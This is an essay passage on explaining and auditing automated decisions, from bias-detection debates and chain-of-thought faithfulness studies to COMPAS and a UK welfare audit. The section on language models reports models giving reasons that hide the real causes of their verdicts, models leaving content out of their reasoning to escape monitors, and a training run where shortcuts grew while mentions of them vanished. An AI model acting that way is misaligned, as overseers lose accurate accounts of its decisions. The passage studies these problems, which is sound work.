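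In *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection*, Ayoobi, Potyka and colleagues (2025) try to connect the treatment of an individual with the treatment of their group. Their program compares two groups' success rates among people who resemble the individual. A user can challenge the comparison by asking whether it includes enough people, whether it omits anyone who falls between those included, and whether both groups are well represented. The last question matters because, as Ayoobi and colleagues note, even a strongly biased model may treat one member of the disadvantaged group like everyone else.

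The method makes the evidence easier to argue about, but its result depends on which applicants count as similar. Among applicants with an income of about 44 and a debt of about 6, suppose the usual shares of each group live in district D. The lender approves only those who live elsewhere, who are 80% of the majority applicants and 20% of the minority applicants, so the gap is 60 percentage points. If similar applicants must also live in the same district, everyone in the comparison lives in D, the lender refuses them all, and the gap is zero. The lender would say that people in other districts are not similar borrowers, but the program cannot settle whether district should count.

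### Whether a factor should count

Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that describing how a model decides doesn't establish whether the basis for its decisions is defensible. People usually judge that by intuition, without noticing that they are doing so. One reader who sees "district −6" thinks of layoffs at a local factory and finds the deduction reasonable, while another thinks of redlining and objects, though the explanation mentions neither.

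Intuition is even less useful for judging unexpected patterns, and finding such patterns is often the reason for using machine learning. If a model deducted six points for applying after midnight, a reader might dismiss this as absurd, or guess that people who apply at that hour are desperate for money. The rule might also mainly penalize nurses and cleaners who work late shifts. Selbst and Barocas conclude that to judge such a rule, people need an account of how the developers arrived at the model as well as of the model itself.

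There is some evidence that intuition is a poor guide to which inputs are fair, even when the inputs are familiar. Wachter and colleagues cite an experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and others, who found that relying mainly on inputs people considered fair slightly increased racial bias and made predictions less accurate. An applicant shown a list of these inputs would probably have been reassured, despite the increase in bias.

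Nyrup reaches a similar conclusion by comparing explanation tools with Betz's version of epistemic transparency. Betz wants scientists to report what would follow from each reasonable choice of method, and explanation programs do something comparable when they vary the inputs and report how much the result depends on each. Both approaches are meant to leave value judgements to other people. Zerilli writes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainability is meant to help people assess whether a decision is justified.

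Nyrup argues that the tools therefore share the weaknesses of Betz's proposal. Scientists make too many choices to work through all the alternatives, and an explanation likewise covers only a few of the possible changes. This can give the false impression that the same factors would matter in similar cases. Many people can't follow a scientist's statement about imprecise probabilities, and they may not understand a distance measured in median absolute deviations either. Scientists also can't put all their know-how into words. With machine learning, the missing knowledge is about how the inputs are related and how the decisions will affect people. The most powerful models are useful because they find relationships that nobody has understood yet.

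The comparison is a good one, though software can test many more variations than a scientist can. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. No scientist could redo an experiment 5,000 times to see which choices mattered. But the programs vary only the inputs to a finished model, and don't try other targets, thresholds or sets of records. If the lender's data would support any deduction for D between 4 and 20 points, the district attribution could be anything from −2 to −10, but the applicant sees only −6. Nyrup concludes only that the tools can't manage value-laden choices on their own.

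### Whether explanations can certify a model as fair

In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that explanations can be unfair even when outcomes are equal. They imagine two loan applicants who differ only in ethnic group and both get loans. The model penalises one heavily for her debt and rewards the other generously for her income. Comparing approvals would not reveal a problem, but the model judges the two by different standards, and they will draw different lessons about how to keep their credit.

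Popoola and Sheppard call explanations fair if people with the same task-relevant characteristics get the same distribution of explanations whatever their group:

P(explanation | relevant characteristics, group *a*) = P(explanation | relevant characteristics, group *b*)

The lender fails this test if only income and debt are relevant. Among applicants with an income of 44 and a debt of 6, district counts for −6 points for 80% of the minority and +6 for 80% of the majority. The definition excludes proxies from the relevant characteristics, so someone has to decide whether district is a proxy or a legitimate sign of risk. Ayoobi and colleagues' method leaves the same disagreement unresolved. The framework also requires explanations to be equally easy to understand and act on in every group, but Popoola and Sheppard admit that no existing metric measures this.

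Their boldest claim is that post hoc methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness" if they use only a model's inputs and outputs. They sketch a proof that any such method will give identical explanations for some pair of models, one fair by their definition and the other unfair. This is possible because an explanation program tests a limited number of inputs, and two models can give the same outputs for all of those but different outputs for others, much as different rules can fit the same data. Companies can also deliberately design explanations to conceal discrimination.

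The claim that a misleading pair of models always exists is persuasive for models with hundreds of inputs, but it does not mean that explanations usually mislead. If there were few enough cases, an auditor could also try them all. With incomes from 0 to 200, debts from 0 to 100 and two kinds of address, the lender's rule has 40,602 possible whole-number inputs, which a computer could run in moments.

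Popoola and Sheppard also say that auditors who rely on these methods get a "lower bound" on fairness. That seems backwards. An audit that finds a problem shows that a model is at least that unfair, but by their own argument a model that passes may still be profoundly unfair. They recommend interpretable models, or training methods that enforce fair explanations, though they concede that even inspecting a model directly requires assumptions about cause and effect.

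### What explanations are good at finding

Defenders of post hoc explanations can point to cases where they revealed faults that ordinary tests missed. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether messages came from an online discussion group about Christianity or one about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of the messages held back for testing. Explanations from LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. Removing the headers wasn't enough, because the classifier then used the names of people who posted often. The score was so high because the test messages contained the same clues.

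Ribeiro and colleagues also mention a medical dataset in which patients' identification numbers were strongly correlated with the diagnosis. That is hard to spot in thousands of rows of data, but an explanation that listed the number as a reason for the prediction would reveal it. A map of the important parts of a skin photograph could likewise draw attention to a ruler that nobody had thought to test for. To help people judge a model by more than single cases, they offer a version of LIME that picks a varied set of predictions to examine. In their experiments, it helped non-experts choose the better of two classifiers.

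In each of these successes, a single suspicious explanation was enough to reveal the fault, and nobody would defend the use of "Posting" or a patient number. A developer who found such an input could delete it, retrain the model and test it again on messages from elsewhere. District is a harder case, because a developer who finds it on the list still has to weigh better forecasts against the burden on the minority.

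Debugging also partly answers Babic and Cohen's other two objections, that post hoc explanations come after the fact and are "insincere-by-design". They compare these explanations with human reasons. To decide whether someone deserves blame, people usually need to know what actually motivated her, not how she justified it later. This is a serious objection to presenting a substitute model's output as the lender's reasons. But a developer looking for faults only needs to find out what happens when an input changes. She can check a counterfactual by running the original model on the changed application. If the score with no debt is 50, the statement about debt is true of the real model, however a program found it. A LIME explanation needs more caution because its numbers describe the substitute. Its users can measure how closely the two models agree on the altered copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues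 suggest showing people that figure.

Explanations can also expose mistakes in an applicant's own file. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual can guide people to the data worth checking, which requires no knowledge of the model or other applicants. Suppose the applicant from D had paid off her debt of 6,000 one month before applying, but the lender's records were out of date. The letter about debt would show her what to correct, and the corrected score of 50 would get her the loan, but the lender would still deduct 12 points from everyone else in D.

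## Reasons that language models give for their own decisions

A lender that uses a language model can ask it to write out its reasons instead of using a separate explanation program. Language models already help to screen job applicants, and Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, note that LinkedIn and Indeed, which process hundreds of millions of candidate profiles, have adopted them for recruitment. Before giving a verdict, the model can write a paragraph on the applicant's strengths and weaknesses. Researchers call text that a model writes before its answer a chain of thought. An applicant can follow it without knowing what a Shapley value is, but a fluent paragraph can be wrong about why the model reached its verdict.

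### When stated reasons are faithful

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the written steps match the process that produced the answer. In a faithful explanation of a decision about a person, the stated reasons are the ones that caused the decision.

Suppose a lender's language model refuses the applicant from D and writes that her debt is too high. That explanation is faithful if her debt was the deciding factor, and unfaithful if the model refused her because of her address and would have given another reason if she had no debt. Nobody can tell which is true by reading the explanation, because she does have the debt and the argument sounds reasonable either way.

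A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it, so only reasons that come before the answer can influence it. Researchers can test whether they do by altering the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Anthropic's Claude models that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning stops halfway, the second half probably did not produce it.

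Researchers look for causes that the text leaves out by changing one input, such as a name, and checking whether the verdict changes and whether the text mentions that input. The lender could run 1,000 applications twice, once with an address in D and once with an address elsewhere. If the verdict changes for 80 of them and the reasons mention the address in 20 of those cases, the reasons include this cause a quarter of the time. The address may also have counted against other applicants without changing their verdicts.

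*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this test in its subtitle, which claims that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That is plausible if a faithful explanation can be incomplete. For example, the model might be stricter about debt for people in D, so that the applicant would have got her loan if she had paid off her debt. The sentence about debt would then be true, but it would leave out the stricter treatment of people in D, which anyone looking for bias would need to know about.

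### Hints and stereotypes

Turpin, Michael and colleagues made the test well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In one version, the right answer to every example was (A). The models then tended to choose (A) even when it was wrong, and wrote arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. In another version, the user suggested an answer. Such cues reduced accuracy across 13 tasks by as much as 36 percentage points. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) treats this study as the foundational demonstration that features of a prompt can systematically influence a modern language model without appearing in its explanations.

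Turpin and colleagues also tested social stereotypes. Their questions described two people, such as a Black man and a white man, and asked which of them was doing something, such as trying to buy drugs. The researchers included a weak clue pointing to one man, then swapped the details so that it pointed to the other. A model that relied on the clue would have changed its answer. Sometimes the models gave the stereotyped answer both times, citing the clue when it supported that answer and ignoring it when it didn't. The explanations never mentioned race as a reason. Each explanation looked acceptable alone, so the double standard was visible only when the two were compared.

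Companies have since trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic researchers repeated the hint test on two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint led the model to switch to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes reasoning models that wrote that they could see no hint in a question while demonstrably using it.

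*Lie to Me* reports an experiment in which three newer reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though it used only hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with the user. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* used no planted hints and also found that reasoning models were generally more faithful, but not entirely so. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to logically opposed questions, with a different argument each time. For example, a lender could ask whether applicant A is a safer borrower than applicant B, and then whether B is safer than A. If the model answers yes to both, at least one set of reasons is a rationalisation.

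### The same résumé under different names

Hints in exam questions are artificial, so Karvonen and Marks tested hiring decisions. They took about 120 real résumés from people in information technology and changed only the names and pronouns, to suggest that the candidate was Black or white and male or female. A language model then decided whether to interview each candidate. Any difference in interview rates between the versions therefore had to come from the names and pronouns.

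Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another told the model to favour neither historically disadvantaged groups nor anyone else. Earlier studies had found that such instructions worked, and Karvonen and Marks confirmed this for simple prompts. They then added details that a real employer might include: the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some runs, they also told the model to accept only candidates in about the top 10%.

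The models tested were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Claude Sonnet. The figures below are the gaps between otherwise identical candidates, in percentage points, averaged from the raw results over the four instructions. Each range runs from the smallest gap among the models to the largest, and every gap of a point or more favoured Black or female candidates.

| Setting | Race gap | Gender gap |
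|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, yes or no only | 0–1 | 1–4 |
| Details about Meta, yes or no only | 7–9 | 3–6 |
| Details about Meta, with written reasoning | 0–4 | 0–4 |
| Details about Meta, top 10% only, with written reasoning | 5–8 | 3–8 |

Some individual gaps were larger than the averages. With written reasoning and the top-10% rule, Gemini accepted 50% of the women and 36% of the men under one of the four instructions. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the gap, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted the statements. Details about General Motors and the software company Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction.

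Asking for reasons seems to have changed some decisions, because the race gap shrank when the models wrote a sentence or two before answering. Karvonen and Marks say that the bias disappeared in this setting, but GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates by almost 4 points. Requiring reasons didn't reliably prevent bias, as the gaps grew again once the prompt included an instruction to select only the best candidates.

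None of this appeared in the models' stated reasons. In the settings with a statistically significant gap, Karvonen and Marks searched the justifications for relevant keywords and had GPT-4o review them. Neither method found any that mentioned race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, in a setting where it accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, its verdict depended on which version of the candidate it saw, but it never acknowledged this in its reasoning.

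One of these résumés belonged to a military IT specialist with about 20 years' experience and a degree in electrical engineering. It got an interview under the name Tamika Williams but not under the name Todd Baker. Both texts listed the experience and degree as strengths, and the untidy format and lack of private-sector work as weaknesses. Williams's text concluded that she deserved an interview despite the format, while Baker's gave the format and the military background as reasons he might not be among the top candidates. Baker could check every statement in his text against his résumé and find the criticism fair. He might then pay someone to redesign the résumé, even though Williams got an interview with the same format.

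Any small change in wording can reverse a close decision, so race or gender may not explain all 63 reversals. The evidence for bias is the gap across the whole set. The models tested were released in 2024 and 2025, and the prompts lacked the detailed job descriptions that real employers use, so the gaps may be a different size in current hiring software.

Removing names would not necessarily solve the problem. In another test, Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added a line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The colleges were either historically Black (Howard and Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown and Emory). Two of the four open models tested favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse by more than 7 points on average. The college was a proxy for race, much as district is in the lender's formula, though it may also have suggested other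 things, such as prestige.

### Editing the representation of race

To find out whether the models' internal representation of race was responsible, Karvonen and Marks changed it. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, or vector, and a concept often corresponds to a particular direction among those numbers. They found the direction for race by comparing a model's average internal activity on texts about white people and on texts about Black people, and did the same for gender. While the model read a résumé, they then adjusted each vector **v**:

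**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*) **u**

Here **u** is the direction for race (with a length of 1), **v** · **u** measures how far the vector **v** points in that direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages were 1 and 3, every vector would then measure 2 in that direction, so the model could no longer use it to tell the groups apart.

This adjustment worked better than the written instructions. In the four open models, the race and gender gaps fell below 2.5 points on average, although one model still favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction. The adjustment also closed most of the gap between colleges, even though the researchers had found the direction using invented scenarios about other people. Race, and not only prestige, had therefore probably affected those verdicts. The result is also direct evidence of a cause inside the model,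 which the written reasons did not provide.

The adjustment lowered one model's score on a general knowledge test by 3.7 points, while the others lost about 1 point or less. When the details about Meta were included, it raised one model's average acceptance rate from 54% to 67% and lowered another's from 40% to 33%. Equal treatment can mean interviewing more people from one group or fewer from the other, and an employer would still have to decide which it wanted. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which companies that rent a commercial model usually don't have.

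### Written reasoning in 2026

Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems. A model that can't multiply two long numbers in one step has to write down intermediate results, and an error in them will usually spoil the answer. A model can judge a résumé without writing out steps, so the text can be a rationalisation of a verdict it would have reached anyway.

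If that is right, written reasoning will become less revealing as models need it for fewer tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has been tracking this by studying monitorability, which AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties behind monitorability were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

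凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use. Still, few screening decisions are as hard as a 40-minute competition problem, so an employer can't assume that a current model needs its written reasons to reach a decision.

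OpenAI's own account has changed over the year. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' limited control over their written reasoning as reassuring, because it makes them less able to hide things there. But Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro already had a strong ability to control its reasoning, which went unnoticed because the test for it didn't exist when the model came out. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic training improves models' ability to reason without writing, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, can increase their control over what they write. It calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models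 will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

Developers can also make written reasoning less informative by training on it directly. Cheng quotes Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that trained on the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. Signs of shortcuts (a form of specification gaming) in the solutions increased by 26%, while terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. The share of shortcuts missing from the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run that did not train on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

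This was one small run on a model that Google never released, but the result matters to anyone who wants to change how a model explains its decisions. If a lender embarrassed by refusals that cite district D penalised its model for writing about districts, the letters might mention only income and debt, with no fewer refusals in D.

Training can also make a model's reasoning more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model for reasoning that carries more information about its eventual output. Other training had made the reasoning of three models less useful to monitors, and this reward improved it in all three. This may not be enough to reveal bias, because reasons can predict a verdict without naming its cause. The text about Todd Baker's outdated format, for example, pointed clearly to a rejection but left out the effect of his name.

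### Using written reasons to look for bias

Written reasons can still reveal real causes. In the Google run, the model's reasoning initially mentioned almost 89% of its shortcuts, so a reader would have learned of most of them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues for monitoring written reasoning for this reason. It accepts that monitoring, like every other known method of overseeing AI, will miss some misbehaviour, and recommends using it alongside those methods. The paper also warns that the ability to monitor reasoning may be fragile, and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect this ability.

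Their argument is about catching misbehaviour, but it also applies to bias if reviewers treat what the text mentions differently from what it omits. If a lender's model writes that an applicant lives in an area with many defaults, a reviewer can test whether the address mattered by running the application again with a different one. If a thousand letters never mention district, the lender has learned very little about whether it affected the decisions. Such omissions failed to reveal bias in the hiring experiment, where the justifications never mentioned race or gender, so they are poor evidence that a lender or an employer is fair.

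Like a counterfactual, the reasons a language model gives can also point an applicant to a mistake in her file, such as a wrong figure for her debt. She can show that the figure is wrong without knowing whether it changed the decision.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not reveal every kind of bias. A model that applied the lender's formula could truthfully write that it refused her because she lives in D, but neither that explanation nor the formula would show who else lives there.

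## Auditing outcomes across groups

An outcome audit compares a system's decisions and errors across groups of people. For example, an auditor can study how a lender treats minority applicants by counting refusals in each group, without examining the lender's formula. She needs records of the decisions and some information about the people they were about. To count errors, she also needs a record of what happened to those people later. The same method works on a four-term formula, a neural network or a human loan officer.

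### Finding discrimination without explaining the model

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan gives a general reason for auditing outcomes. People usually want an interpretable model as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination. Krishnan argues that they can often pursue those aims without anything resembling an interpretation of the algorithm, and that treating interpretability as the problem leads them to overlook other solutions. She also doubts that knowing what causes a network's output would justify that output. She compares such an explanation to that of a person who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing (quoted in Pedeferri's 2021 summary, also titled *Against Interpretability*).

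Her argument is especially plausible for discrimination, which often leaves a pattern that anyone with the right records can measure. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the health-care software by comparing patients' scores with their illnesses, and changing what the software predicted removed most of it. The hiring experiments with language models found gaps between groups that never appeared in the models' written reasons.

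*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), by Jon Kleinberg and others, argues that discrimination should be easier to prove when algorithms are involved than when humans decide alone, because investigators can examine the data that went into an algorithm and test its outputs. For example, they can run a lender's software twice on the same application with one detail changed. This test would be harder to run on a loan officer, who would remember the first version. But the paper says the law should require developers to keep detailed records, and warns that without safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect.

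Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, find Krishnan's conclusion too quick. They suggest that interpretability may be like money, which is useful for so many ends that it makes sense to pursue it without a specific one in mind. *Machine learning in medicine* contends that seeing the algorithm's reasoning would have made even Obermeyer and colleagues' task easier. That is doubtful, because they already knew that the software predicted spending, and the bias came from that target. The comparison with money is more persuasive when an auditor has found a gap between groups and does not know why it exists.

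### Setting up an audit

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a machine-learned model and a regulator orders an audit. The auditor has to make four decisions:

1. **Groups.** She could compare minority and majority applicants, men and women, or older minority women and everyone else. She also needs to find out who belongs to each group, which is hard if the lender doesn't record ethnicity.
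2. **Outcome.** Refusals are the obvious thing to count, but interest rates or delays may matter just as much.
3. **Measure.** She can compare how often the model refuses people in each group, or how often it makes a particular kind of mistake.
4. **Source of truth.** To count mistakes, she has to know who would really have defaulted, from evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own verdicts.

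The last decision is difficult because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could approve everyone for a trial period and record what the model would have decided. A cheaper method is to approve a random sample of the people the model would refuse.

With this information, the auditor can calculate four common measures. A "positive" here is a prediction of default, which leads to a refusal.

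- The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of reliable borrowers whom the model would refuse.
- The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of defaulters whom the model would approve.
- *Precision*, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of refusals that are correct because the applicant would have defaulted.
- The *selection rate* is the share of the whole group that the model would refuse. Equal selection rates mean that this share is the same in every group, whatever the members' repayment records.

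### Why the measures conflict

Suppose the trial includes 1,000 minority applicants, of whom 500 default, and 1,000 majority applicants, of whom 300 default. These default rates are higher than most lenders would tolerate, but they keep the arithmetic simple. The difference between the groups might result from the expensive loans that earlier lenders offered in D.

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
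| Defaulters the model would refuse | 300 | 180 |
| Defaulters it would approve | 200 | 120 |
| Reliable borrowers it would refuse | 200 | 120 |
| Reliable borrowers it would approve | 300 | 580 |
| Precision | 300/500 = 60% | 180/300 = 60% |
| False negative rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/300 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |
| Selection rate | 500/1,000 = 50% | 300/1,000 = 30% |

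A refusal is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the model misses the same share of defaulters in each. Yet the model is more than twice as likely to refuse a reliable borrower from the minority as one from the majority.

This follows from the different default rates. Let *N* be the size of a group and *p* its base rate, the share of members who would default. The model correctly refuses *p* × *N* × (1 − FNR) people. For each correct refusal there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongful ones, so the number of wrongful refusals is

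*p* × *N* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing this by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people who would have repaid gives

FPR = (*p*/(1 − *p*)) × ((1 − PPV)/PPV) × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.40 for the minority and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.17 for the majority. If two groups have different base rates, an imperfect model that catches some defaulters can't have the same precision, false negative rate and false positive rate in both.

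The lender could reduce the minority's false positive rate to 17%, but if it kept precision at 60%, the model would have to approve 74% of minority defaulters instead of 40%. A more accurate model would shrink the gap with a smaller trade-off, if the lender could find one.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Researchers worked out this conflict during an argument about COMPAS, a secret commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. In May 2016, Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an audit based on public records. They collected the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who faced no new charges, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did face new charges, it had rated 28.0%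 of Black and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

That July, the developer, Northpointe, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measures. A judge who sees a high score doesn't know what the defendant will do, so the judge needs to know how often such scores are right. By ProPublica's own figures, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended. On this measure, COMPAS treated the two groups about equally.

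Both sides had calculated correctly from the same records. About 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants faced new charges, so a tool with similar precision for both groups was bound to have different error rates for them.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed this in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, using the formula above. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently proved a related theorem in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. The first of their three conditions is that the score is calibrated, so that, for example, 30% of the people in each group with a score of 30% reoffend. The second is that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't reoffend also have the same average score in both groups.

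The core of the proof is short. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate *p*. Let *x* be the average score of those who reoffend and *y* the average score of those who don't. Then

*p* = *p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y*

which rearranges to *p* × (1 − *x* + *y*) = *y*. If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* is different, the equation can hold for both only when *y* is 0 and *x* is 1. The score would have to be 100% for everyone who will reoffend and 0% for everyone else. Short of perfect prediction, all three conditions can therefore hold only if the base rates are equal.

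Writers still often report the dispute as if ProPublica's measures were the only ones. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* mentions a finding that COMPAS made biased predictions against African-American defendants, without naming the measure of bias. The finding holds when bias is measured by false positive rates, but not when it is measured by precision.

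### Choosing a measure

The theorems don't determine which measure matters most. A reliable minority borrower can complain that her risk of wrongful refusal is 40%, while a reliable majority borrower's is 17%. A loan officer may want to equalise precision, so that "refuse" is equally good evidence of default whichever group the applicant belongs to. Someone who blames past redlining for the difference in default rates may want equal selection rates, and accept more errors in order to undo some of the damage. These people could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whose losses matter and who should bear the burden of past injustice, which an auditor can't resolve by collecting more data.

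An auditor could ask the public which differences in accuracy between groups are fair. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate imaginary systems for detecting cancer in two racial groups. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated three combined systems: one with 88% accuracy for both groups, one with 83% for both, and one that kept the original 88% and 78%. When the separate models differed like this, participants often judged the system that preserved the difference to be fairer. They preferred equal accuracy when the separate models performed equally well or when they weren't told how those models performed. They were also less willing to accept a difference if they thought it came from poor data collection rather than from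 a harder task.

Tong and colleagues recruited through a university's engineering department, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups on data science, so the results may not represent the general public. A larger survey wouldn't settle what lenders owe to a minority whom most people are content to see refused loans. But the participants' interest in causes seems reasonable, and this is a problem for auditors because none of the four measures identifies causes.

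### An audit of benefit claims

Recent government audits involve the same choices. New claimants of Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, can ask for an advance on their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to refer requests that may be fraudulent to staff, who approve or refuse each one. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports an audit of requests made between April 2024 and March 2025. The table gives each group's rate divided by the rate in a comparison group, so 1 means equality. DWP counts a referral as correct if staff refused the payment, so the last column compares precision.

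| Group | Comparison group | Referrals by the model | Referrals that staff upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figures for claimants aged 55 to 65 look bad on both measures. The model referred them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and staff upheld those referrals little more than half as often. The figures for non-UK nationals show the same pattern as in the COMPAS dispute. Their referrals were about as likely to be correct as those of UK nationals, but the model referred their requests more than twice as often. Staff were therefore also more than twice as likely to investigate one of their requests and then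 approve it.

DWP considers a result good when the two ratios are both above 1 or both below 1. Couples passed this test because both of their ratios were below 1, but staff upheld referrals of couples only about a quarter as often as referrals of single people. An auditor who wanted equal precision would rank couples among the biggest problems and find little wrong with the figures for non-UK nationals, while one who wanted equal referral rates would do the reverse.

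The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and kept the model in use, but promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. It pointed out that a person makes every final decision, that the model was 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as random selection, and that the median delay for requests that staff approved after a referral was one day. These facts are relevant, but someone still has to judge whether catching more fraud justifies delaying payments to people who may urgently need the money. That judgement is hard to check because the audit gives ratios but not the number of honest claimants the model referred.

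### What the records leave out

The audit checks the model against decisions by DWP staff, who don't see its risk rating or know whether it referred a request. They also receive randomly chosen requests. These precautions stop them from just agreeing with the model. But if staff were more suspicious of foreign claimants than of others with the same evidence, the extra refusals would count as correct referrals and make the model look more precise. The same problem affects COMPAS, since new charges depend on policing as well as on what defendants do.

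Missing information about groups also limits audits. Of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law, DWP could measure only age. Claimants don't have to answer questions about the others, and the department won't analyse a characteristic unless at least 70% of them answer. This avoids unreliable figures, but auditors then can't detect a disparity by ethnicity, sex or disability. Auditors have the same problem with a lender that never asks about ethnicity.

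Even when the records are complete, some groups are too small for a reliable comparison. Suppose the lender's trial includes 20 older minority women who would have repaid, and the model would refuse 5 of them. Their false positive rate is 25%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. That range includes both the majority's 17% and the minority's 40%. DWP's model referred claimants aged 66 or over 49 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but the older group made up 0.1% of the data, and the department advises caution about the figure.

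Ferrara argues that auditors should replace fixed cut-offs with statistical tests suited to the size of each group, and state the smallest disparity they could have detected. Fixed cut-offs can cause false alarms in small groups and hide real differences in large ones. DWP calls a ratio "notable" only if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25. Claimants aged 25 to 34 had a referral ratio of 1.13, which is not notable under this rule, although the difference was statistically significant.

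The records don't show some harms. The one-day delay covers only people whose requests staff approved. An honest claimant whom staff wrongly refused is recorded as a success for the model, and people who never apply because they fear an investigation don't appear at all. An auditor could learn about these harms only from other sources, such as complaints, appeals or interviews.

### Comparing people who are alike

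A gap between groups may have an acceptable explanation, so auditors often compare people who are similar in other characteristics. The result depends heavily on which characteristics they choose. For example, the 7.2-point gap under the lender's original formula disappears if the auditor compares only people in the same district.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, illustrate this mistake with the 1971 US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which sharply limited how many Black employees were eligible. The Court found that the requirement had little to do with how well people did the job. An analyst who compared only employees with the same schooling would have missed the disparity at issue.

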